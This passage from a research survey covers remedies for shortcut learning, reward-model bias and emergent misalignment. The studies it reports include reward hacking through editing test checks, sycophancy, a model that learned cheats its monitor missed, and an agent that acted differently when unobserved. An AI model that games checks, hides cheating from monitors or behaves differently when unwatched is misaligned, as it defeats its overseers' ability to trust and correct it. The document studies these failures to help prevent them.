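Retraining the last layer also cannot use a feature the network never learned. It would probably not have helped the CoinRun agent whose internal activity seemed to contain no information about the coin. Using medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that the method could improve performance on the worst group but left the network susceptible to shortcuts.

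### Comparisons with well-tuned ordinary training

Researchers usually compared these methods with their own version of ordinary training, using their own datasets and settings. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives using the same procedure on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks. They tested each network on images from an environment it had not been trained on, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons. When they chose settings by accuracy in the training environments, average accuracy in the unseen environments was 67.0% for ordinary training, 66.0% for IRM, 65.5% for group DRO and 67.2% for the best method.

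On the coloured digits, accuracy depended on which environment was used to choose the settings. With settings chosen in the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. With settings chosen in the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. A trainer who picks the network that does best on confounded data will pick one that uses colour, whatever objective it was trained with. Examples that separate the cues are therefore needed to choose a network as well as to train it. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that even methods that train without group labels use them to select the final network.

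This comparison is weaker evidence against group DRO than against IRM. It used whole environments as groups, rather than combinations of label and shortcut, and in six of the seven datasets the environments differed mainly in how the images looked. Learning to classify sketches by training on photographs is a different problem from learning to ignore a background.

Newer comparisons mostly agree with the old one. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and sensor data. The best specialized method beat ordinary training by less than one point at judging sentiment, but scored 78.2% against 69.9% at diagnosing motor faults. Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal overall, which understates the motor result. Still, no method was reliably better, and one of the best at recognizing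 actions in kitchen videos came last on motors.

In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a new causal method improved average accuracy by two to four points on three benchmarks when the pretrained part of the network stayed frozen. When the experimenters fine-tuned the whole network on one of the tasks, the method scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for invariant risk minimization (IRM).

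Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, made the conflicts much rarer than most earlier tests had. Each of their artificially confounded datasets had 800 training images, and a group that broke the correlation had only eight. They compared last-layer retraining and group DRO with an automated form of counterfactual data, in which an image generator makes the smallest change that reverses the network's answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed. If it hasn't, the network was relying on a shortcut, and the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

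| Average accuracy over the groups | Uncorrected | New last layer | Group DRO | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square (shortcut: background) | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (shortcut: watermark) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (shortcut: sex) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Medical images (shortcut: colour cast) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

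Counterfactual images gave the best result in six of nine tests, but they did not help at all in another version of the medical task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to last-layer retraining, which works better with fresh examples than with the reused ones it was given here. The counterfactual method also had a great advantage because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. The teacher supplies the missing information, so the method can work even if the training data contain no examples in which the cues conflict.

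An automatic tool labelled the groups well when the shortcut was background brightness, but produced no usable labels when the shortcut was a person's sex. With only two validation images in a rare group, choosing the best network depended largely on luck.

### Shortcuts in reward models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, and those scores serve as the reward in training. It usually learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. If accurate answers also tend to be longer, the marks are consistent with a preference for either accuracy or length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text among the possible shortcuts.

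Agreement with the user is a more harmful confounded cue. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used public reward models to score answers to questions that contained a misconception. Each question had 64 answers that agreed with the misconception and 64 that corrected it. For a significant share of the questions, the agreeing answers got a higher average score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a significant preference for agreement in all five reward models it tested, though the preference was much smaller in the four newer models.

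Ordinary test pairs may not reveal such shortcuts because, as in the training pairs, the misleading cues usually occur in the answer people preferred. *BiasReducer* (2026) therefore uses a test of 1,000 pairs in which the answer people rejected is at least 30% longer than the one they preferred and has at least as much formatting.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) apply counterfactual data to this problem in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. In their method, Crome, a language model first lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

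A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, so these pairs can contain shortcuts of their own. Crome therefore also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If the question is about taxes, a long answer about volcanoes is no better than a short one, and a reward model that still prefers the long one must be using something other than relevance. With $d$ for the difference between the two scores and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the losses are

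$$\text{preference: } -\ln\sigma(d)\qquad\qquad \text{tie: } -\tfrac12\big[\ln\sigma(d)+\ln\sigma(-d)\big].$$

The first falls as the better answer's lead grows. The second is lowest when the scores are equal.

With one 9-billion-parameter model, Crome raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%. An earlier method that also augments the data reached 82.5%. Crome's largest gain over that method was in safety, where it scored 87.1% compared with 74.7%. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 tests that altered the wording or layout of the text without changing its meaning, but it did worse than the earlier method in three of six comparisons on a set of difficult chat questions.

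The designer does not have to name any shortcuts in advance, which is an advantage because there may be many. But Crome relies on a language model to name the qualities that matter. If that model confused confidence with accuracy, its rewrites would train the reward model to make the same mistake. The tie labels also assume that an answer has no merit apart from its question, which is doubtful for qualities such as harmlessness, though the safety results show no sign of damage.

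A designer who can name a shortcut can take the stricter step of preventing the model from rewarding it directly. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up scores for named behaviours, each weighted by its own coefficient. When researchers fitted it to the preferences of a Gemma model that was following Anthropic's constitution, sycophancy received a positive coefficient, although the constitution discourages it. They then required undesirable behaviours to have coefficients of zero or below. This is a hard bias, so no number of misleading preferences can give sycophancy a positive coefficient. Sycophantic responses could still earn reward through another behaviour that tends to accompany sycophancy.

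That risk seems to be common. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias in a reward model shifts training pressure towards others. It cites an experiment in which training a language model to exploit a preference for either length or sycophancy also increased the other. A designer also cannot simply remove every link between length and reward, because longer answers sometimes deserve higher scores for containing more information.

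## Supplying the undesired trait during training so that it is not learned

In inoculation, the developer supplies the undesired trait during training from a source outside the trainable weights, so that training pushes the weights less toward it. The developer then removes that source before anyone uses the model. Inoculation leaves the training examples unchanged, whereas counterfactual examples and group labels separate confounded cues by changing the data or how much each example counts.

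### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

The simplest way to supply the undesired trait is through an instruction. The developer adds a request for the trait to each training prompt, fine-tunes the model on the original answers, and leaves the request out when the model is in use. Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* introduced this method (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025).

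Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to a set of maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts also contained the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, often in capitals, although this training had included no English answers. When the prompts instead contained an instruction to use capitals, the model afterwards answered in Spanish in ordinary lower case.

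The method also works when the two traits occur in different examples. A model trained on half Spanish and half French answers used Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that game a stated evaluation, and unpopular tastes in art and music. It almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and showed it without the instruction. This is evidence that the instruction's effect is selective, but a developer who also wanted secure code would need a different instruction.

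Wichers and colleagues tested smaller models in four settings. In one, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on programming solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than before training, even though every training solution was a cheat. The model had probably learned the task's format from these examples without learning to cheat.

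Another experiment tested a shortcut of a kind that usually takes conflicting examples to prevent. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a high rating and the others always had a low one. The test data reversed this link. Training with an instruction that described the link recovered most of the accuracy that the model would otherwise have lost to the shortcut, while instructions about an irrelevant link, such as one with shoe size, did much worse. The developer has to know what the correlation is, but doesn't need examples that break it.

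### Why less error leads to less learning

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. Wichers and colleagues express a similar idea in a formula. Let $b$ be how often the model shows a trait before training without the instruction, $p$ how often it does so with the instruction, and $T^{*}$ how often the training answers show it. If training brings the model's behaviour with the instruction up to $T^{*}$, and a fraction $k$ of the change carries over when the instruction is absent, the level afterwards is

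$$T_{\text{after}}=b+k\,(T^{*}-p).$$

Suppose a model shows the undesired trait 5% of the time and the desired trait 10% of the time. The training answers show the undesired trait 95% of the time and the desired trait 90% of the time, and $k$ is 0.8.

| What the instruction elicits before training | Undesired trait afterwards | Desired trait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | 77% | 74% |
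| Undesired trait at 65% | 29% | 74% |
| Undesired trait at 95% | 5% | 74% |
| Undesired trait at 95%, desired trait at 60% | 5% | 34% |

A good instruction therefore elicits the undesired trait strongly and the desired one hardly at all. When Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on its own answers, inoculating against brevity prevented the model from becoming brief and left it almost as playful as ordinary training did. But inoculating against playfulness also prevented it from learning empathy, presumably because playful answers tend to be empathetic too.

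The formula also follows from the Rescorla-Wagner rule if we treat the instruction as one cue and the rest of the conversation as a second. The instruction starts with a strength of $p-b$ and the second cue with $b$, so the prediction error is $T^{*}-p$. The cues share this error in proportion to their salience, and $k$ is the second cue's share. If the instruction already elicits the trait as often as it appears in the data, the error is zero and the second cue gains no strength, as in blocking. This connection is inferred from the mathematics; Wichers and colleagues did not use it to derive their formula.

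One of Tan and colleagues' experiments closely resembles Kamin's procedure with the noise and the light. They first taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers with the instruction "You are Bob". This limited how much the model learned to answer in Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did, although the name would not have had this effect before the first stage. The equivalent instruction for Alice worked less well, and it is unclear why.

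Other evidence only partly supports the formula. In four comparisons, instructions that elicited more of the undesired trait before training gave better results after it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But none of the instructions made the Qwen base model cheat on the programming problems before training, and some still inoculated it. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's agreement with wrong answers far more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Preliminary experiments in two settings also suggested that inoculation weakens with longer training, unlike complete blocking in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which lasts however many joint trials follow.

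Some of the researchers at first had a different explanation. They thought that a model that cheats because the user asked it to is still following instructions, so training should not teach it to disobey. In the discussion of the post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project rejects this theory and argues that the instruction works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not strengthen a cheating persona. In the formula, this is the case where $p$ exceeds $T^{*}$ and training reduces the trait.

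### Use in production training

Learning to cheat can affect a model's wider behavior, as learning to write insecure code can. A model rewarded for gaming a programming test could learn only that trick, or it could become more like an assistant that cheats whenever it can. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to exploit flaws in the reward during Anthropic's production reinforcement learning also became misaligned more broadly. Dubiński and colleagues describe how further training on human feedback left one model misaligned only in some contexts. Telling the model during training that exploiting these flaws was acceptable removed the implication that it was misbehaving. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite a resulting 75% to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment.

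Anthropic has continued to use the method. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that the company's risk reports describe it as part of high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites a 2026 experiment in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

General instructions worked well in Anthropic's training, whereas Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific ones. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* attributes the difference to where the training answers come from. In fine-tuning on fixed examples, a developer can write a specific instruction only by knowing how the model will cheat. In Anthropic's kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers with the instruction in place, so any cheating that occurs is something the instruction made reasonably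 likely.

However, the instruction may also encourage the model to look for ways to cheat. In 2025, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues proposed a variant called recontextualization, in which the model generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. If a few bad answers still get through, the second prompt provides an explanation for them, so the model is less likely to learn to misbehave without that prompt.

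### When the trait is tied to the prompt

In the Rescorla-Wagner version of the formula, the two cues share any remaining error. One of these cues is the instruction, so the model learns to show the trait when the instruction is present. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of their six models more willing to misbehave on request. A developer could tolerate this if only the exact instruction brought the trait back.

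Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction to be malicious. The model looked aligned in ordinary tests, but it became misaligned even under some benign instructions, such as a request to be truthful. Those instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

In another experiment, 90 of about 3,000 training examples matched details of Hitler's biography, and each of the 90 asked for an unusual answer format. Models trained in the ordinary way said they were Hitler 31% of the time when tested with that format. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of them, the persona largely disappeared when no instruction was present, but it returned almost 100% of the time with the original instruction. Similarly structured instructions could also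 bring it back, even one with the opposite meaning, though the rate for a single one of these instructions ranged from 0% to 90% across models. A differently worded inoculation worked much better, and the persona then returned only with instructions very close to the one used in training.

Unlike in production training, the model in these experiments trained on fixed answers it had not written. When GPT-4.1 trained on deliberately false answers it had written itself, benign and opposite instructions no longer made it misaligned. The exact inoculation instruction still made it misaligned 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the answers. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it.

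*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports tests on three models with 6.9 billion parameters. A strong instruction during training reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3%, and some of the protection remained even when the instruction was also present at the test.

A fixed instruction can suppress traits that it does not mention. In the first row of the table above, training with an instruction that elicits neither trait still leaves both less common than ordinary training does, because the model has partly learned to show them only when the instruction is present. In some experiments, even an irrelevant statement has this effect. A comparison with a model trained without the instruction can therefore exaggerate how selectively the instruction works, unless the experiment also measures a desired trait and includes an irrelevant instruction.

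### A few clean examples

Adding examples that separate confounded cues, the remedy described earlier, also works here. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) consider data in which 95% of the examples show both traits and 5% show only the desired one. They add the inoculation instruction to the mixed examples and pair the clean ones with various other prompts, including some that reject the undesired trait. They also repeat the clean examples until these make up a quarter of the training examples. The clean examples show the model what to do when nobody asks for the undesired trait. In the two-cue learner, this resembles presenting the general cue alone without the outcome.

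The researchers tested this method, stratified inoculation, on six combinations of model and traits. In one, they trained a model to answer in French but not in capitals, and in another, to give historical background but not dangerous sports advice. In all six, when prompts did not request the undesired trait, models trained this way showed it less often than models trained with plain inoculation. On average, they also kept more of the desired trait. Plain inoculation still did worse when it used the same repeated examples, so the prompts attached to those examples mattered too.

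The undesired trait spread much more when Dymkiewicz and colleagues put mixed examples into the clean set, but inoculating clean examples by mistake made little difference. Repeating a small clean set is therefore safer than adding doubtful examples to it. A repeated 5% set prevented the trait from spreading about as well as an unrepeated set five or ten times larger.

Models trained this way still show the undesired trait if someone asks for it. Replacing half of the bad answers under the inoculation instruction with clean ones made the instruction elicit the trait about half as strongly. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also trained models to respond to the instruction only when it included a password, which a company could delete from users' messages. But Africa and Holmes later found that altered versions of the password could still trigger the behaviour.

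### Sycophancy and the limits of suppression

Some undesired traits consist of several behaviours. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which users proposed answers to maths problems, and the assistant praised them and confirmed the answers. Because the users were always right, the model could learn either to check answers or to agree with everyone. Telling the model during training that the user was correct reduced its later agreement with wrong answers. Telling it to praise the user reduced its later praise, but it still agreed with wrong answers.

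Inoculation removes a reason to learn to agree with the user, but the model needs other training to learn to correct the user's mistakes. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports tests of 16 instructions in two positions on a similar maths task. Placing the instruction after the user's message reduced agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average, and by 55.3 points in the best case. Yet the model corrected the mistake less than 0.6% of the time in every condition. Instead it refused, gave no usable answer, or objected while keeping the mistake.

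### Supplying the trait through internal activity

Instructions work only if the model understands and follows them. A developer can supply the trait more directly by changing the model's internal activity. In preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the developer first finds a direction $v$ in that activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. During fine-tuning, the model's activity $h$ at a chosen layer becomes

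$$h' = h+c\,v,$$

where $c$ sets the strength. The added vector already pushes the model towards the trait, so the weights need to change less to fit the examples. The developer removes the vector after training.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on examples of either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Without steering, scores for the trait rose to between 89% and 100%.

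| Trait score after training with the strongest steering | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Only Llama's sycophancy fell below half. The models' general knowledge and the coherence of their answers hardly changed, but steering for hallucination affected how often they complied with harmful requests. A test of abilities alone would miss this. On one benchmark, compliance fell from 61.0% to 22.0% for Llama and from 72.3% to 4.4% for the smaller Qwen model. The hallucination examples had probably made the models less likely to refuse, and the vector counteracted this. Steering for sycophancy had smaller effects, and Llama's compliance on the same benchmark rose from 8.2% to 11.9%.

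Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers chose the layer for the larger Qwen model without testing others. But the side effects on refusals are large enough that developers should measure them before relying on the method. These effects suggest that the vector for one trait can include part of another, much as playful answers also express empathy.

### Inoculation adapters

A vector adds the same push to every word, whereas a trained set of weights can respond differently to each one. Riché and colleagues therefore supply the trait with an adapter, a small LoRA correction to the model's weights. The method has three stages:

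1. Train an inoculation adapter on examples that show only the undesired trait. These can concern a different subject from the main training data.
2. Freeze that adapter and attach it to the model. Then train a second adapter, the task adapter, on examples that show both traits.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with only the task adapter.

The model trains with weights $W+U+A$, where $W$ is the original weights, $U$ is the inoculation adapter and $A$ is the task adapter. $U$ is removed after training, so people use the model with weights $W+A$. Because $U$ already produces the undesired trait during training, $A$ has less of it to learn.

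An inoculation adapter can keep a model from learning abilities that no instruction would elicit. Riché and colleagues tested this by training a model on French answers written in a cipher that shifted the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight and so on, so that "chat" became "jpjd". The model could not use this cipher on request, so inoculation prompting did not prevent it from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it had never seen an ordinary French word during this training.

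Adapters also did better than instructions with a safety-trained model that refused to produce hate speech when instructed to, and with a base model that did not follow instructions reliably.

Riché and colleagues compared the methods in nine setups covering five model families. On average, the basic adapter suppressed the undesired trait strongly but kept less of the desired trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Two variants, which let the model learn how strongly to apply the adapter to each word, kept more of the desired trait but suppressed the undesired one less. No other method they tested, including concept ablation and a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers, was better on both measures. But the confidence intervals for these averages are wide and the ranking changed between setups, so it is unclear how much better the adapters are.

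The controls are more convincing. A frozen adapter with random weights gave about the same result as ordinary training, so the adapter's content mattered. An adapter for an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the desired and the undesired trait, which suggests that models can tie what they learn to an adapter as they do to a prompt.

Removing the adapter seems to leave fewer ways to bring the trait back than inoculation prompting does. In three setups, models trained with inoculation prompting showed the undesired trait when given prompts that negated the original instruction, copied its structure or shared its keywords. Riché and colleagues found no new effects of this kind with the basic adapter, but found some with the more flexible of the two variants. They also found none for the basic adapter in an automated search through longer conversations, but they call this weak evidence because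 other prompts might still work.

### A label that users cannot type

Africa and Holmes keep the prompt but write it as a word that users cannot enter. A language model reads text as tokens, each with its own list of numbers. The researchers add a new token and train only its numbers. They teach the model what the token means with about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the undesired trait and one without it. The token is then the entire inoculation instruction during fine-tuning, which also includes clean examples, as in stratified inoculation. Before deployment, they delete the token's numbers so that nothing a user types can produce the token.

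They tested the method on versions of Qwen, Gemma and OLMo with 27 to 32 billion parameters. In the main tests, the training answers gave reckless advice but also included historical background, which was the desired trait. The comparison below is for advice about extreme sports. It includes GRAFT, a method of routed updates that directs what the model learns from harmful examples into separate weights and then deletes those weights.

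| Model and method | Misaligned answers when a user types the English label | Danger of advice without the label (0 to 1) | Answers with historical background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, stratified inoculation | 32.1% | 0.137 | 96.2% |
| Qwen, learned token | 0.1% | 0.119 | 98.5% |
| Qwen, routed updates | 0.0% | 0.084 | 89.2% |
| Gemma, stratified inoculation | 19.5% | 0.124 | 77.0% |
| Gemma, learned token | 5.6% | 0.120 | 89.2% |
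| Gemma, routed updates | 0.0% | 0.079 | 12.7% |
| OLMo, stratified inoculation | 12.2% | 0.244 | 48.5% |
| OLMo, learned token | 1.0% | 0.216 | 48.8% |
| OLMo, routed updates | 0.0% | 0.112 | 75.7% |

The typed label is a somewhat unequal test, because only stratified inoculation used those words in training. Africa and Holmes therefore also tried translations, descriptions of the trait and other ordinary prompts. In the sports and finance tests, none of these raised the danger of the learned-token models' advice more than 0.02 points above the original model's, on the scale from 0 to 1. In the medical tests, some prompts recovered the trait. An automated search that used the model's weights recovered much of the trait in Gemma and some in OLMo, but not in Qwen.

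Much of the benefit comes from using a token that nobody can type. Across the sports and finance tests, typing the English label produced misaligned answers 17.9% of the time after training with that label, 2.0% after training with a new token that had no trained meaning, and 1.8% after training with a token that had one. Training a meaning into the token reduced the average danger of ordinary advice from 0.152 to 0.129. It also made the trait harder to elicit with other words, since text resembling an untrained token could still bring the trait back.

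The method did not work on every trait. After training on sycophantic answers, Qwen agreed with wrong answers 29.8% of the time without inoculation, 27.4% with the learned token and 17.7% with stratified inoculation. In the harassment test, the typed label was itself a request for a mean reply. Qwen's replies to it scored 50 out of 100 for harassment with the learned token and about 25 with stratified inoculation. The choice of token also mattered on a programming task. Four tokens trained in the same way resulted in cheating rates between 4% and 14% on new problems, and Africa and Holmes found no reliable way to pick the best one in advance.

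Routed updates gave safer ordinary advice than the token in all three sports tests, but greatly reduced the historical background in Gemma's answers. On OLMo, they did better than the token on every measure in the table. Their main advantage is that they can work even when a monitor misses some harmful examples. The comparison does not test this, because the researchers knew which examples were harmful.

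The two methods also leave the model in different states. When Africa and Holmes restored the deleted token, the reckless behaviour came back, so training had hidden the trait instead of preventing the model from learning it. They think hiding an ability could be useful when it is dangerous in general but legitimate for trusted users, such as knowledge of cyberattacks. Hiding it offers much less protection if a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone who has them can also change the model directly.

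## Confining updates and making some lessons hard to learn later

Deleting the token that triggers an unwanted trait leaves the trait in the weights. A developer could remove more by deciding before training which weights will store the trait, then deleting them afterwards. Ordinary training does not allow this, because each example changes weights throughout the network.

### Gradient routing

A training step has a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change to reduce the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed leaving the forward pass alone and masking the backward pass. In the simplest version, an example $x$ changes weight $i$ by

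$$\Delta w_i=-\eta\,m_i(x)\,g_i(x),$$

where $g_i$ is the ordinary gradient and $m_i$ is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. Every weight still contributes to the output.

To remove an ability by routing, the developer adds new units to the network, lets the examples labelled as unwanted change mainly those units, and deletes the units after training. Routing has an advantage over discarding the labelled examples when the labels miss some unwanted ones, although discarding seems simpler.

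A small calculation shows why. Let an unwanted behaviour have strength $r+f$, where $r$ comes from weights the developer will keep and $f$ from weights the developer will delete. Every bad example calls for a strength of 1, so the error is $e=1-r-f$. An unlabelled bad example raises $r$ and $f$ by $\eta e$ each. A labelled one raises only $f$, by $2\eta e$, so its total effect is the same. If a share $p$ of the bad examples has labels, the average changes are

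$$\Delta r=(1-p)\,\eta e,\qquad \Delta f=(1+p)\,\eta e,$$

and $r$ ends at $(1-p)/2$. With filtering, the unlabelled examples keep raising $r$ until it reaches 1.

| Share of bad examples labelled | Behaviour left after filtering and long training | Behaviour left after routing and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

If the labelled examples come first, $f$ reaches 1 and blocks any change in $r$, as the noise blocked learning about the light in Kamin's rats. The calculation assumes that labelled and unlabelled examples teach the same thing. If the labels miss a different kind of bad behaviour, $f$ may not help predict it.

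Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption, and they found it in a 303-million-parameter language model. During training, they let the word "California" change only the weights that feed one number in the model's internal activity. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not restricted updates from those words.

Another experiment compared routing with filtering as ways to remove stories about forests and trees from a small model's training. When some of these stories had no label, routing removed more than filtering did. When all of them were labeled, filtering withstood retraining best. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and routing more data increased this effect.

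The damage was larger in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the units that held virology raised the model's error on ordinary web text even more than on biology. Brief further training repaired most of this damage. After the model was also retrained on two biology examples, its error was still 0.182 above the original on biology and 0.032 above it on web text, so some of the removal had lasted.

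Routing can also help when a reward function cannot always distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach a diamond in a small grid and avoid a ghost. The reward function distinguished the two only under oversight, which was present some of the time and visible to the agent. An agent that learned from reward alone avoided ghosts under oversight and went to nearby ones without it, much like an agent that lies only when it is not being audited. The routed agent had separate modules for diamonds and ghosts, and each outcome identified under oversight updated the matching module. Using only its diamond module, the routed agent did about as well with 5% oversight as the other agents did with 30%.

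### Selective gradient masking

Cloud's group masked activity inside the network, which also alters the gradients that reach earlier layers. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) masked the weight gradients directly and divided the training text into three kinds.

| Training text | Weights used in the forward pass | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled for removal | All | Only those to be deleted |
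| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as safe | Only those to be kept | Only those to be kept |

The safe text teaches the model to work without the weights it will lose, which should reduce the damage from deleting them.

In the first experiment, researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. A fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, so the model read 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the deletion, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

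The labels in that experiment missed text at random. A more realistic test used English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier labelled each article by subject, and some articles labelled as other subjects also contained biology. Selective masking removed more biology from a 254-million-parameter model than filtering out the biology articles. It also removed more than a stricter filter that discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science too, while keeping more knowledge of those subjects. The penalty was equivalent to about 5% of the training compute.

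In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each sensitive subject its own module and tested the method on models with up to 5 billion parameters. One training run could replace five separately filtered models, because a developer can keep or delete each module. Adding small adapters to a filtered model worked about as well when every text had a label. When half the labels were missing, the modules isolated the sensitive subjects much better than either the adapters or filtering. Anthropic has not applied the method to its Claude models, and it warns that some abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

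### GRAFT

In reinforcement learning, the labels usually come from a monitor that checks for cheating. Subtracting reward when the monitor flags cheating encourages the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFT, a method that uses the monitor only to decide which weights an example can change. Detected and undetected cheating earn the same reward, so hiding it earns the model no extra reward.

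GRAFT adds two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete. Both are active while the model attempts its tasks. Unflagged attempts update both adapters, while flagged attempts update only the one to be deleted, at double strength. Without the doubling, flagged cheats would be reinforced less than unflagged ones, and the monitor would again act as part of the reward. For some of its training, the model works on separate tasks with only the first adapter active.

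In the main experiment, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It could edit the program that checked its answer, and the monitor detected only one kind of edit, which replaced the test with one that always passes.

| Training | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| Penalty when the monitor objects | about 26%, all of it invisible to the monitor |
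| Two adapters, without routing | about 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

The model trained with the penalty stopped replacing the test and instead removed the check that each number was used once. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model never cheated. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the GRAFT model solved about 16 percentage points more of the problems than it had before training.

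The result may depend on how the model learned to cheat. With both adapters active, it soon learned to replace the test, a detectable cheat that earned full reward. Training then put little pressure on it to do anything else, so the undetectable cheats never became common. This resembles blocking, but it works only if the model learns the detectable cheat first.

That cannot explain a second experiment, in which a larger model learned from a fixed set of recorded programming sessions. Half the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When the researchers told the trained model to cheat on 99 tasks, it cheated on none. A model trained on perfectly filtered sessions cheated on about 30% of the tasks. Each figure comes from a single run, and most methods had similarly low rates of cheating without the instruction. Absorption might be responsible, but the evidence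 is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the weights meant for Spanish, whereas Ward and colleagues saw no such clear separation in exploratory tests.

GRAFT can also delete part of a skill the developer wants, because honest attempts update both adapters and one of them is thrown away. If a model starts cheating on every attempt, it has no honest successes to learn from, and a penalty can work better. When Africa and Holmes tried GRAFT on a programming task, Gemma wrote correct code 32.3% of the time, compared with 62.8% for inoculation with a learned token. The Qwen runs failed. On a task about harassment, GRAFT did much better than the token for Qwen and OLMo.

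### Removing a concept during training

Gradient routing decides where a model stores a lesson. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to prevent the model from using a particular concept to learn the lesson. Riché and colleagues describe it as projecting the model's internal activity away from the directions that represent the concept, in both the forward and the backward pass. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the activity $h$ becomes

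$$h'=h-VV^{\top}h .$$

The fine-tuning examples then cannot strengthen the concept at that point in the network, because no activity or gradient passes along those directions.

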